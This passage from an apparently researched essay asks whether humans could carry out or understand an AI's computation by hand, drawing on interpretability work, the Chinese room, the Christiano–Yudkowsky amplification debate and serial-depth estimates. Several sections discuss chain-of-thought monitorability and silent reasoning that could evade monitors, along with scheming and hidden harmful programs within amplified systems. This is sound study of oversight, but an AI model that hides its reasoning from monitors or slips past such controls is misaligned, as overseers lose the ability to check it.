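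Addition may also be an unusually alien example. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento instead. Most people would take the same two steps, although the model also had a shortcut that went straight from Dallas to Austin. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The team found this kind of planning in about half of the poems it examined.

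At this level, the model and a person take the same steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but nothing suggests that a person's brain gets from one step to the next the way the model's layers do. These examples are also selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing. On the other three quarters, the model could be taking steps that are much harder to recognise, and a method built on features that people can name would tend to miss them.

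### Shared concepts

The evidence that current AI systems work like people inside is stronger for their concepts than for the steps they take to reach an answer. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated 4,442 words. The ratings covered emotion, how readily a word calls up a mental picture, and how much it involves the senses or movement. Both models matched people closely on ratings that didn't involve the senses or movement, but less closely on those that did. Such a model should therefore be better at judging how sad the word "funeral" is than how much "kneading" involves the hands. GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and the study links its gains to training on images.

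The gap for the senses suggests that some human concepts depend on having a body, or at least on data that these early models lacked. But a model can learn a lot from text alone. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gave language models a task that required inferring concepts from context, and examined the lists of numbers they formed. These lists predicted human judgements and aligned with patterns of activity in human brains. This is evidence that the models and people divide the world into similar concepts, but it doesn't show that they use those concepts in similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that understanding a model's representations requires studying what they do in the whole system.

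Researchers have also compared models with one another to test the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that networks become more alike as they improve. The researchers who proposed it in 2024 measured whether two networks place the same items close together. Suppose two networks each arrange six words: cat, dog, oak, elm, car and van. Both place cat nearest to dog, oak nearest to elm and car nearest to van, so their nearest neighbours match perfectly. Their overall arrangements still differ if one network puts the animals near the trees, because both are alive, and the other puts the animals near the vehicles, because both move.

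Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that some of the apparent agreement between networks came from the way researchers had measured it. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 each have 2,304, so reporting only the best-matching pair gives larger networks more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, Gröger's team compared the real scores with scores from shuffled items, where any agreement had to be chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours after the correction, but the trend largely disappeared in several measures of the overall map.

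In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend. They showed that this can happen when researchers apply it to the best score across many layers, so larger models might be converging on one overall map after all. However, the original evidence consisted of agreement about neighbours, which they regard as one of the weakest forms of agreement, while the hypothesis predicts one of the strongest.

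*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge, even with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus about what they are converging on. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a test of the link with people. If brains and models share one representation of reality, whatever makes models more like each other, such as size or ability, should also make them more like brains. Like the convergence argument, even a clear positive result would leave open the possibility that the networks resemble us because they learned from human material, or that more capable machines will move on to better concepts.

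### Predicting people's choices and mistakes

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) set out to make a machine behave like people, mistakes included. In *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025, they further trained an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, someone might choose repeatedly between two slot machines that pay out at different rates. The model, also called Centaur, receives a written description of the experiment and the person's choices so far, then predicts the next choice.

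Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models. It could still predict choices when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure. These results suggest that Centaur's outputs resemble people's, including their errors, because people in such experiments often choose badly and Centaur has to predict those choices too.

Critics object to the further claim that Centaur is a model of human thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers who judge only by outputs may count a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equivalent. For example, a player at the slot machines might keep a running average of what each machine has paid. A program could predict that player's choices by finding similar sequences in its records, without calculating averages or wanting to win.

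*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought, and that the same approach could model any behaviour, human or not. A language model trained on millions of records of where pigeons peck might become very good at predicting their pecks, but that wouldn't show that it thought like a pigeon.

The critics are right that Centaur could behave like people without following the same steps, but this doesn't show that the steps differ. Binz and colleagues also have some evidence that goes beyond outputs. After the extra training, Centaur's internal activity lined up better with recordings of human brain activity. Its success on altered tasks also makes it less likely that it only looks up old answers. But many processes could still produce the same predictions, and choosing between them requires tracing Centaur's steps, as Lindsey and colleagues did for addition in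 another model.

A language model can make the same arithmetic mistake as a person for a different reason. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work on why language models make mistakes when adding long numbers, such as those with ten digits. The wrong answers tend to be off by one. In that account, the model represents the carry by a signal that can take in-between values, and noise sometimes pushes the signal across the boundary between one digit and the next. A child who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 writes 85, with a tens digit that is one too low. A model could make the same error on a longer sum because of noise in its carry signal rather than forgetting.

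Another reason Centaur is poor evidence about superintelligence is that its designers trained it to match people. Developers who want a machine to outperform people have good reason to train it not to make human mistakes. Centaur shows that a machine can reproduce many of our choices, but that this takes deliberate effort.

### Solving hard problems without written working

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the part of their work that looks most human, because it reads like a student's notes. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row. It can take more by writing down an intermediate result, reading it back and continuing from there, much as a person does on paper.

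To measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, researchers make it answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this with 43 sets of test questions. It reports the result as a time horizon. A model has a time horizon of ten minutes if it gets half of the tasks right that typically take a person ten minutes.

AI models' ability to solve problems without written working has grown quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran on new models before their release. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the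 earlier models had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people and don't measure how many steps the model takes. A pocket calculator can instantly do a multiplication that would take a person several minutes, so solving a 40-minute problem doesn't show that a model has done 40 minutes of human thinking.

Part of the improvement seems to come from better prediction of text. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), found that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict ordinary text better. Some changes to the network's design also help.

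Models can also use text that contains no reasoning. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the researcher put meaningless filler, such as a row of counting numbers, before the answer. The model processes every filler token, so each one gives its layers another place to compute. Models from before 2024 couldn't take advantage of this. Counting to a hundred before answering might also help a person, but only by giving them time to think about the problem.

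Redwood Research suggests that models that reason without writing might drift further from human patterns of thought, because human text would no longer constrain their reasoning. That is plausible, since a written chain of thought has to use words that people invented. But silent reasoning isn't necessarily alien. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas without writing "Texas", and people do much of their thinking without words. Written working isn't a reliable guide either, as the model's account of carrying the 1 showed. Silent reasoning alone therefore doesn't show whether a model thinks like a human. It does make the question harder to answer, because researchers have to trace the model's internal steps, and a 40-minute competition problem is far longer than a two-digit sum or a question about a state capital.

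## Whether carrying out a process means understanding it

Researchers can look up every number inside a language model but still struggle to trace its steps. People who ran the model by hand would see the same numbers and do every calculation themselves, but they would not necessarily understand it any better. Three thought experiments, from 1961, 1978 and 1980, suggest that people could do such work perfectly and learn almost nothing about what it was for. Their inventors devised them to argue about whether machines can think or feel, but the workers would learn just as little whichever side is right.

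### A stadium that translates Portuguese

In *The Game* (1961), a short story by the Soviet physicist Anatoly Dneprov, Professor Zarubin invites 1,400 young mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" in a Moscow stadium. He reads out strings of 1s and 0s to one of them, and each player applies a small rule to the string they receive and passes the result to a neighbour. The narrator's rule is to keep the first four digits, so 111010 becomes 1110. After a few hours everyone is hot and bored, and one student goes home early.

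The next day Zarubin tells the participants they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them speaks. They had acted out a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian team served as its memory, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar and the Russians held the dictionary. In English, the result reads, "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator guesses that the student who left caused the error.

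Dneprov's professor, Zarubin, thinks the game proves that machines can't think. He argues that if 1,400 mathematicians had no idea what they were doing, nobody can credit radio valves and magnets with thoughts. Golovin, a delegate, objects that single neurons don't think either, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that in that case the air above the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that no player could conceive of.

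Golovin gave up too soon. Zarubin's reasoning would imply that no brain can think, since no neuron understands what it is doing. But the game doesn't support Golovin much either, because translating one sentence with a dictionary and some grammar rules takes little understanding, whoever does it.

The garbled word is more useful here than the argument about thinking. Anyone who could read the finished sentence would see that its last word was wrong, but the players saw only a few digits at a time. Zarubin noticed the mistake because he had written the program and could read the answer. If he had not been able to understand the answer either, the mistake might have gone unnoticed.

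### A nation that works as a brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the American philosopher Ned Block attacked functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, might be the state that results from injury and causes worry and a cry of "ouch". In the simplest version of functionalism, a table like one of Turing's describes a whole mind. Block illustrated the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents.

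| State | Someone puts in 5 cents | Someone puts in 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| First | Give nothing and go to the second state | Give a Coke and stay in the first state |
| Second | Give a Coke and go to the first state | Give a Coke and 5 cents change, and go to the first state |

The table fits anything that behaves this way, whatever is inside it. Block imagines a vastly larger table that describes you, and a robot whose head is full of little men, each responsible for one cell of the table. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's only job might be to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, who use two-way radios to control an artificial body for an hour, while satellites display the current state.

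People often retell this story with one person playing each neuron, but there aren't enough people for that. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and China had about a billion people in 1978, so each person would have had to play about 86 neurons. With today's population of 1.4 billion, each would have to play about 60.

Block instead gave people cells of a table, and thought that a billion might be enough. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put the minimum at a 1 followed by 30 million zeros, as Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*. A single table needs so many cells because it has to list combinations. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a hundred million switches have roughly the Churchlands' number. A crowd that divided the work by neuron would avoid this problem, because each person would need rules for only a few neurons,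 not for every state of the whole brain.

Block also considers the objection that the nation would be too slow to count as a mind. He answers that we might meet creatures who looked almost lifeless until we watched them in time-lapse films and saw them talking to one another. Their slowness wouldn't make them less intelligent.

Block accepts that the nation could respond as you would, but he doubts that it would have any mental states, especially feelings such as pain. He doesn't think that having people as parts always rules out a mind, though. In another of his stories, tiny people build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them so that the ships behave like ordinary matter. You move to their part of the universe, eat food made of these ships, and after a few years consist mostly of them. Block thinks you would still think and feel as before. The pilots would know a lot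 about particles but nothing about your thoughts, so even Block accepts that a mind can depend on workers who don't know what it is thinking.

### The man who answers in Chinese

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) responded to some researchers' claim that a program that answered questions about short stories literally understood them. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If you ask whether he ate the hamburger, the program answers no, although the story never says so.

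Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a story in Chinese, some questions about it, and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The rulebook is so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. Those answers look just as good from outside, but he understands the English stories and doesn't even know that the Chinese symbols tell a story.

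His argument has four steps:

1. A person can carry out any program by following its rules.
2. A person who answers questions in Chinese this way doesn't understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing that would give it more understanding than the person has.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to make a computer understand.

Step 1 is the same idealisation as in the Turing-machine argument. Searle's critics generally accept step 2 and mostly attack step 3. According to the systems reply, the person in the room corresponds only to the computer's processor, and it is the whole system, including the rulebook, the notes and the stores of symbols, that understands Chinese. Searle finds it absurd that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could do so in conjunction with "bits of paper". A letter to The New York Review of Books objects that this phrase makes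 the rest of the system sound trivial. That is fair, because a rulebook that could deal with any question about any story would have to contain an enormous amount of information about restaurants, tempers and everything else.

Searle's better answer is to get rid of the paper. Suppose the man memorises all the rules, does every step in his head, and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, since it is only a part of him.

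Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man would then have two minds in one head. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a set of lecture notes, compares him to someone with multiple personalities, and to a Mac that emulates a Windows PC. The emulated PC exists entirely inside the Mac, but it can freeze while the Mac keeps working. Likewise, if you asked the man in English what happened to the hamburger in the Chinese story, he would have no idea what you meant, but he would write down the right answer if you wrote the question in Chinese.

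Searle replies that the two supposed minds are nothing like each other. The English-speaking one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other has only rules about which symbol follows which. The only reason to say the second one understands is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that a stomach could also count as processing information, although nobody thinks stomachs understand anything.

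Searle is right that good answers don't prove understanding in his sense. But when he calls the Chinese symbols squiggles, he is describing how they look to the English speaker, and his critics never claimed that the English speaker understood them. Neither side has a test for understanding that the other would accept.

Searle argues that even simulating a brain synapse by synapse would not be enough to produce understanding. He imagines the man in his Chinese room opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity, but Searle says they would lack its physical power to produce understanding. He accepts that machines can think, and says that people are such machines.

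| View | Does the worker understand Chinese? | Does anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No | No |
| Systems reply | No | Yes, the worker, rulebook and notes together |
| Two minds in one head | No | Yes, a second mind that the worker's own steps produce |

The Turing-machine argument is about what workers can do, so only the middle column matters to it, and there everyone agrees.

### What the workers could explain, predict or correct

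If the Turing-machine argument is right, people could in principle run a superintelligence. The intelligence would then belong to the process they carried out, as the translation did in Dneprov's stadium. Searle would deny that the process understood anything, but the process would be no less capable for lacking understanding, since he grants that the Chinese room answers as well as any native speaker. Someone who agrees with him about machines therefore still has to consider what such a process could do.

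Suppose a large population works through a program for many years, and the result is a design for a power station. A worker asked why the design has a second cooling pump could show you some sums but not give you a reason. The workers also couldn't have predicted the pump, because often the only known way to find out what a program will produce is to run it. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody knows whether a program that searched for exceptions would ever find one.

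The workers could correct some mistakes without understanding the design. If three people did each step separately and went with the majority answer, they would catch most slips, and one student's early departure wouldn't have spoiled Dneprov's sentence. But if the rules were wrong, all three would get the same wrong answer and wouldn't notice.

The people carrying out the simulation might not know that they were doing anything except sums. In another version of Searle's story, some of the symbols that reach the man come from a robot's camera, and some of those he sends out move its arms and legs. He doesn't know that there is a robot, so if it picked up a knife, he would be helping it without any chance to object.

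The workers could still come to understand the program, though studying it is a different job from running it. They have its rules and could study them after work, and Deutsch would expect them to succeed eventually.

### Christiano's plan to amplify a trusted assistant

In 2018, Yudkowsky applied the same point to a plan for building safe AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had proposed capability amplification, which means building a stronger system by organising many copies of a weaker, trusted one. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) consists of Yudkowsky's criticisms with Christiano's replies. They mainly discuss alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the aims that people want it to. In outline, the plan works like this:

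1. Train a model to imitate a sensible, well-meaning person who works for one day.
2. Give a person a hard question and many copies of the model. The person splits the question up, the copies answer the pieces, and the person puts the answers together.
3. Train a new model to give the answers that this whole group would give, but faster.
4. Go back to the second step with the new model in place of the old one.

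Suppose the person always has ten copies and the imitation is perfect. The first group does 11 days' work on a question, one by the person and ten by the copies. Each copy in the second group does the work of the whole first group, so the second group does 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 days' work, and the third, by the same calculation, does 1,111.

Christiano offered AlphaGo as a model for this. Its neural network suggests moves, a search looks several moves ahead to find better ones, and the network then learns to suggest those. Yudkowsky answered that AlphaGo has an outside check, because the rules of Go settle who has won, while a group of people has only its own opinion about whether its answers are improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting one person think for as long as they like, but he expects people would eventually reach good enough answers that way.

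### A bureaucracy in which nobody sees the whole

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what the group would look like if no model had yet learned to imitate it. Christiano described people who each live for one day and route questions to one another's phone numbers, and none of them has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps fair.

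Yudkowsky sides with the systems reply and thinks the room could understand Chinese. But he points out that the man inside couldn't order food to his own taste. If someone pushed a Chinese menu under the door and the rules led the man to choose fish, he would get fish even if he hated it, because he wouldn't know he was ordering dinner.

The same applies to moral preferences. Yudkowsky argues that if good people operate the parts of a Turing machine and none of them sees the whole, their goodness doesn't pass to the machine. Letting them break the rules whenever they see fit wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell which changes would make the outcome better. (By the same reasoning, a stadium full of crooks could run a perfectly harmless program.)

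Yudkowsky then challenged Christiano to consider a group whose members each start the day knowing only arithmetic, are clever enough to learn algebra by evening, and then disappear. He asked how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks.

When you train a network, you use the slope of its error to decide which way to adjust its internal numbers. The curvature measures how quickly that slope changes as you adjust them, and the Hessian is the table of all these curvatures. A network with a million of these numbers has a Hessian with a million rows and a million columns, or a trillion entries, which is too many to write out. Hessian-free methods compute how the curvature affects one chosen direction at a time, without building the table.

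Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, which he admitted was already out of date, because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it. You can explain curvature to a driver by talking about acceleration, but he thought an engineer would need real calculus to use the method. A group member who has just reached algebra has no time to learn calculus.

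The group could still succeed if its members unknowingly ran a program cleverer than they were. Yudkowsky compares each member in that case to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. Like Vinge's sped-up dog, this dog never gains any human insight. The machine it operates might, though, and the dog's good nature would not affect how the machine used that insight.

He also wondered whether people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. His doubt seems too pessimistic if they can leave notes, since each day's people could start from what earlier people wrote. But the notes would help only if a newcomer could absorb them before evening.

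### Christiano's replies

Christiano called the difficulties legitimate but said that Yudkowsky had misread him as claiming that a system is aligned because its parts are. He thinks bad aims come from specific "optimization pressures", which arise when something in a system keeps selecting whatever does best by some measure. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful selection of this kind, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful selection, and repeat.

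Selection can do harm even when the people choosing are honest and careful and nobody intends to deceive them. Suppose a panel chooses the best of several business plans, and one plan in a million is worthless but worded so persuasively that the panel would prefer it to any honest plan. If the panel considers ten plans, it will almost certainly not see a misleading one. If it uses a program to generate ten million plans and pick the one the panel would rate highest, about ten will be misleading, and one of those will win.

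One reader objected that there is always pressure of this kind, since even human employees often serve themselves at their employer's expense. Christiano answered that people bring their whole evolutionary history to work with them, and that removing such pressures was his goal, not something he had already done. He listed three that worried him:

- people in the group might deliberately use powerful methods in order to compete, and be unable to control them;
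- ideas might spread through the group because they were good at spreading, whether or not they were true;
- a person's own behaviour might occasionally turn to harmful scheming.

He thinks there are plausible ways to deal with all three. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that aligned members can still set up a harmful search together, which would bring back the original problem. As a further safeguard, he wants each new model to have an overseer more capable than itself. The amplified group could be that overseer, but only if its greater ability included noticing what was wrong with the model.

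Christiano's second reply is that knowledge can be spread across people. A reader had worried that members could make new discoveries only by becoming "human transistors". Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The reader thought they probably could, but that ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match one scientist with a week, even though they would have about 10,000 times as much time in total. Another reader said that even with week-long shifts, if a project is complicated enough, each scientist might spend the whole week catching up and then have to leave.

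Christiano answered that no one person needs to have all the knowledge. For example, a theory might describe reality as the one thing that meets two conditions, with a different person responsible for each condition. Detectives who knew that a thief had been in Paris on Monday and owned a red car could divide their search in a similar way. One clerk could list the people who were in Paris that day, another could list the owners of red cars, and a third could look for a name on both lists without knowing about the theft.

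The group would find the thief although no clerk knew how, so Christiano is right that a group can use knowledge that none of its members has. But the third clerk also illustrates Yudkowsky's problem. The clerk would do the same work if the name belonged to a dissident whom a secret police force wanted to arrest. Christiano answers that understanding what a process is for is also a task that people may be able to split up. Some clerks would look for names while others worked out what the search was for.

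His third reply was that he and Yudkowsky should test the matter by finding simple tasks on which they would predict different results. He described their dispute as one about "the decomposability of cognitive work", meaning how far people can break hard thinking into pieces. Testing seems right, because they already agree that good workers don't guarantee a good whole, and neither could settle by argument alone whether the pieces of a hard problem would make enough sense for someone to notice an error. Experiments on factored cognition, in which people solve problems in small parts without seeing the whole, are an attempt to find out. Someone in the discussion forecast good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, the same person said that they hadn't arrived, and that progress had been reasonable but much slower than hoped.

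Someone can also understand part of a process, rather than all of it or, like the dog, none of it. One reader pointed out that a company's executives know its general plans without knowing the details, and that companies usually misbehave only moderately. Similarly, someone who couldn't follow the calculus could still understand that Hessian-free optimisation is a faster way to train a network, and judge whether that network ought to exist. Knowing the purpose is enough when the danger is in the purpose, but not when it is in the method, as when a medicine has a side effect.

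### Forbidding the workers to run programs

One proposed fix is to tell members of the group never to run arbitrary programs. Unlike transistors, people can refuse tasks. If they refused any task whose purpose they didn't understand, the group would be more like a committee and less like a computer.

A difficulty with this is that systems often become universal by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of examples, warns that almost any sufficiently complex system may be able to run any program unless its designers take care to prevent it. This includes systems that seem to have nothing to do with computing. Attackers exploit this by building a working computer out of parts meant for other purposes.

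An office could become universal in the same way. Suppose one clerk keeps a row of 1s and 0s on file and changes a digit on request. A second keeps a bookmark in the row and moves it one place left or right when told. A third receives messages such as "the digit is 1 and the label is S", looks them up on a sheet and tells the other two what to do. If the sheet contains the rules of a universal machine and the clerks have enough paper, they can run any program. Each is doing ordinary office work, and none has knowingly broken the ban. It would be hard to write a stricter rule that stopped them, because a group that couldn't store information, look things up or follow instructions wouldn't be very useful.

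Being able to run any program doesn't make a group dangerous, just as it doesn't make a laptop dangerous. Somebody has to supply a harmful program, or the group has to come across one while searching for something else. The ban would usefully stop honest members from running a strange program on purpose, but it would do much less against an outsider who hid a program in an innocent-looking question and let the group carry it out piece by piece.

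Limiting what each member sees has a similar drawback. Very short messages leave little room for a clever lie, so a person who sees only short messages is harder to manipulate, but also less likely to notice that the group as a whole is doing something odd. Auditors who followed a sample of questions all the way through would soon suspect clerks who spent all day exchanging 1s and 0s. A program that worked through sensible English sentences would be much harder to spot, because the auditors would have to understand what all the sentences added up to, and the group had divided up the work so that nobody would need to do that.

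## How long people would take to run an AI system by hand

Before electronic computers, offices of clerks did much of the world's serious arithmetic by passing numbers to one another. Most clerks did not need to see the whole calculation. Their records show how fast and accurately people can follow a program.

In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions, more accurate than any that existed. He recalls in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that he divided his workers into three sections. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight calculators with some advanced training worked out starting values and checked the results, and everyone else only added and subtracted. De Prony later said this last section had 150 to 200 people, but the payroll suggests it never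 had more than about 25.

Adding was enough because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences always grow by 2. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36, without multiplying. Logarithms are less regular, but a few rounds of differences approximate them closely enough over a short stretch of the table.

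One worker did about 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. Over a ten-hour day, that is one every 36 to 40 seconds, often with numbers of a dozen digits or more. Two teams did all the work independently so they could compare results, and the job took about three years.

A much larger office, the Mathematical Tables Project, opened in New York in 1938. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it had 450 staff by 1940, making it the largest computing organisation in the world, and it produced 37 volumes of tables. It was part of a job-creation scheme, so most of its staff used pencil and paper even though desk calculators were common. One group calculated and another checked the results. NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, says users found few if any errors in the tables.

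### Richardson's hall and Turing's chess game

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson wanted people to calculate the weather faster than it changed. While serving as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War, he worked out by hand how the weather at two points should have changed on one day in 1910. The result was badly wrong because of flaws in his starting data, but forecasters still use essentially the same method.

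In his 1922 book, Richardson imagined 64,000 people calculating the world's weather in one enormous hall, seated in tiers around a giant globe. History of Information's *Imagining Using 64,000 Human Computers to Predict the Weather* describes a conductor at the centre who would shine a beam of light on any area that was running ahead or falling behind.

*Richardson's Forecast-factory* (Lynch, 1993) found that Richardson's forecasting hall was too small. His map needed 6,400 pairs of grid squares to cover the globe, and he assigned 32 people to each pair, for a total of 204,800. That many people would only have kept pace with the weather. The hall would have needed over a million people to work five times faster and produce a forecast in time to use it. Lynch also doubts Richardson's statement that his own calculation took six weeks. Richardson's other figures imply about 960 hours of work,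 so he would have had to work day and night.

Turing tried something closer to running an AI system by hand. In 1948 he and his friend David Champernowne wrote a chess program that scores a position by adding up points, such as 10 for a queen and the square root of the number of moves a piece can make. No computer was ready to run it, so in 1952 Turing followed its rules on paper in a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie, and lost in 29 moves. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives his time per move as fifteen to twenty minutes in one place and more than half an hour in another. A modern computer takes under five milliseconds per move with the same program.

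In 2004 programmers at the software company ChessBase turned the rules into a working program, whose moves differed from Turing's recorded moves in ten places. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own version and found most of the same differences. They most likely came from Turing's own mistakes. On his first move, he advanced his king's pawn two squares, which scored 4.2. Advancing it one square would have scored 4.4, with 0.2 less for the pawn's advance but 0.4 more for the king's safety. Turing probably never calculated this, since any chess player knows that the king is in no danger so early in the game.

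Champernowne later admitted that he and Turing had been "a bit slapdash". Turing had written that this kind of work takes strict discipline, but he lacked it. Knowing how to play chess also made him worse at following the program, because it tempted him to skip steps.

### An estimate for a language model

A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, needs about 200 billion operations for each token, because it multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. The times below assume that a person takes ten seconds for each operation.

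| Workers | One token | An answer of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,000 years | 630 million years |
| 10,000 | 6 years | 63,000 years |
| 8 billion | 250 seconds | 29 days |

The table depends on these assumptions:

- The model uses all 100 billion parameters for every token. Some models use only a fraction of theirs, and the largest may use more than this.
- The only work is multiplying and adding with the parameters. This leaves out reading the question and comparing each token with earlier ones.
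- Everyone on Earth works, including babies, and nobody sleeps.
- The work divides perfectly, so nobody ever waits for anyone else's result.
- Every number is already in front of the person who needs it.
- Nobody makes a mistake.
- Someone has already found the right parameters.

Allowing for sleep makes a modest difference. If everyone worked eight hours a day, the 29 days would become 87. Ten seconds per operation is a reasonable guess. De Prony's workers took nearly four times as long to do an addition, but their numbers were much longer than those in a language model. Multiplying is slower than adding, but if each number can take only 256 values, as in some compressed models, workers could look up any product in a printed table of 65,536 entries. The assumptions about waiting, delivery and mistakes matter far more.

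### Steps that have to wait for other steps

A model can't start on a token until it has finished the one before, and within a token each layer needs the results of the layer below. The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another, however many workers there are. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) study how much a model can work out before it has to write something down. They explain how to count serial depth using a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the layers multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

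| Part of the network | Operations | Steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 8 | 2 |
| Second layer | 32 | 4 |
| Output | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 47 | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps if two people each add a pair and then one of them adds the results. The whole calculation takes one person working alone 47 steps, or nearly eight minutes. A group needs nine steps, or a minute and a half. There are never more than 16 multiplications to do at once, so adding a seventeenth person would not save time.

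Real models need many more steps in a row. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Google's Gemma 3 27B, with 27 billion parameters, needs at most 11,662 per token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit of 13,750 for the newer Gemma 4 31B. At ten seconds a step, 13,750 steps would take 38 hours, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would take 44 years instead of 29 days. A better arrangement of the work might need fewer steps, but a few of the steps are calculations such as exponentials, which would take a person much longer than ten seconds.

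The model in the estimate has about three times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B, but it would probably not be three times as deep. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a standard model's depth is proportional to its number of layers, and larger models have wider layers as well as more of them. Gemma 3 27B has 27 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B but only 2.6 times the depth. If the larger model also takes roughly 13,750 steps, each step contains about 15 million operations on average. A crowd of 15 million people would therefore take at most 75 hours or so per token, and adding the rest of humanity could only cut that to 38 hours. It would be better to split everyone into about 500 crowds and answer 500 questions at once.

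A crowd would be better suited to running a model like DiffusionGemma, which starts with a block of random tokens and improves the whole block over up to 48 rounds, instead of writing one token at a time. Based on figures from Engels and colleagues, a block of 256 tokens takes at most about 608,000 steps in a row, whereas the corresponding ordinary model would take up to 5.4 million to write the same number of tokens. The crowd would have to do far more arithmetic, because it would recalculate every token in every round, but it would have spare people to do the extra work.

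John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, called the number of steps a calculation must do one after another its "logical depth". *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) reports his view that this depth could reach ten million or more in a computer, and that the brain probably needs much less because it has many slow parts working at once. A crowd of people also works this way, so it does well when many steps can be done at the same time and badly when most must be done in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, some problems cannot be solved by any calculation of reasonable size and low logical depth, so no crowd could solve them quickly.

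### Passing the numbers round

At each step, people also have to wait for someone to deliver the numbers they need. The next table assumes ten seconds of work per step, 13,750 steps per token, and enough people to do all the work that can be done at the same time.

| Time to deliver each result | One token | An answer of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
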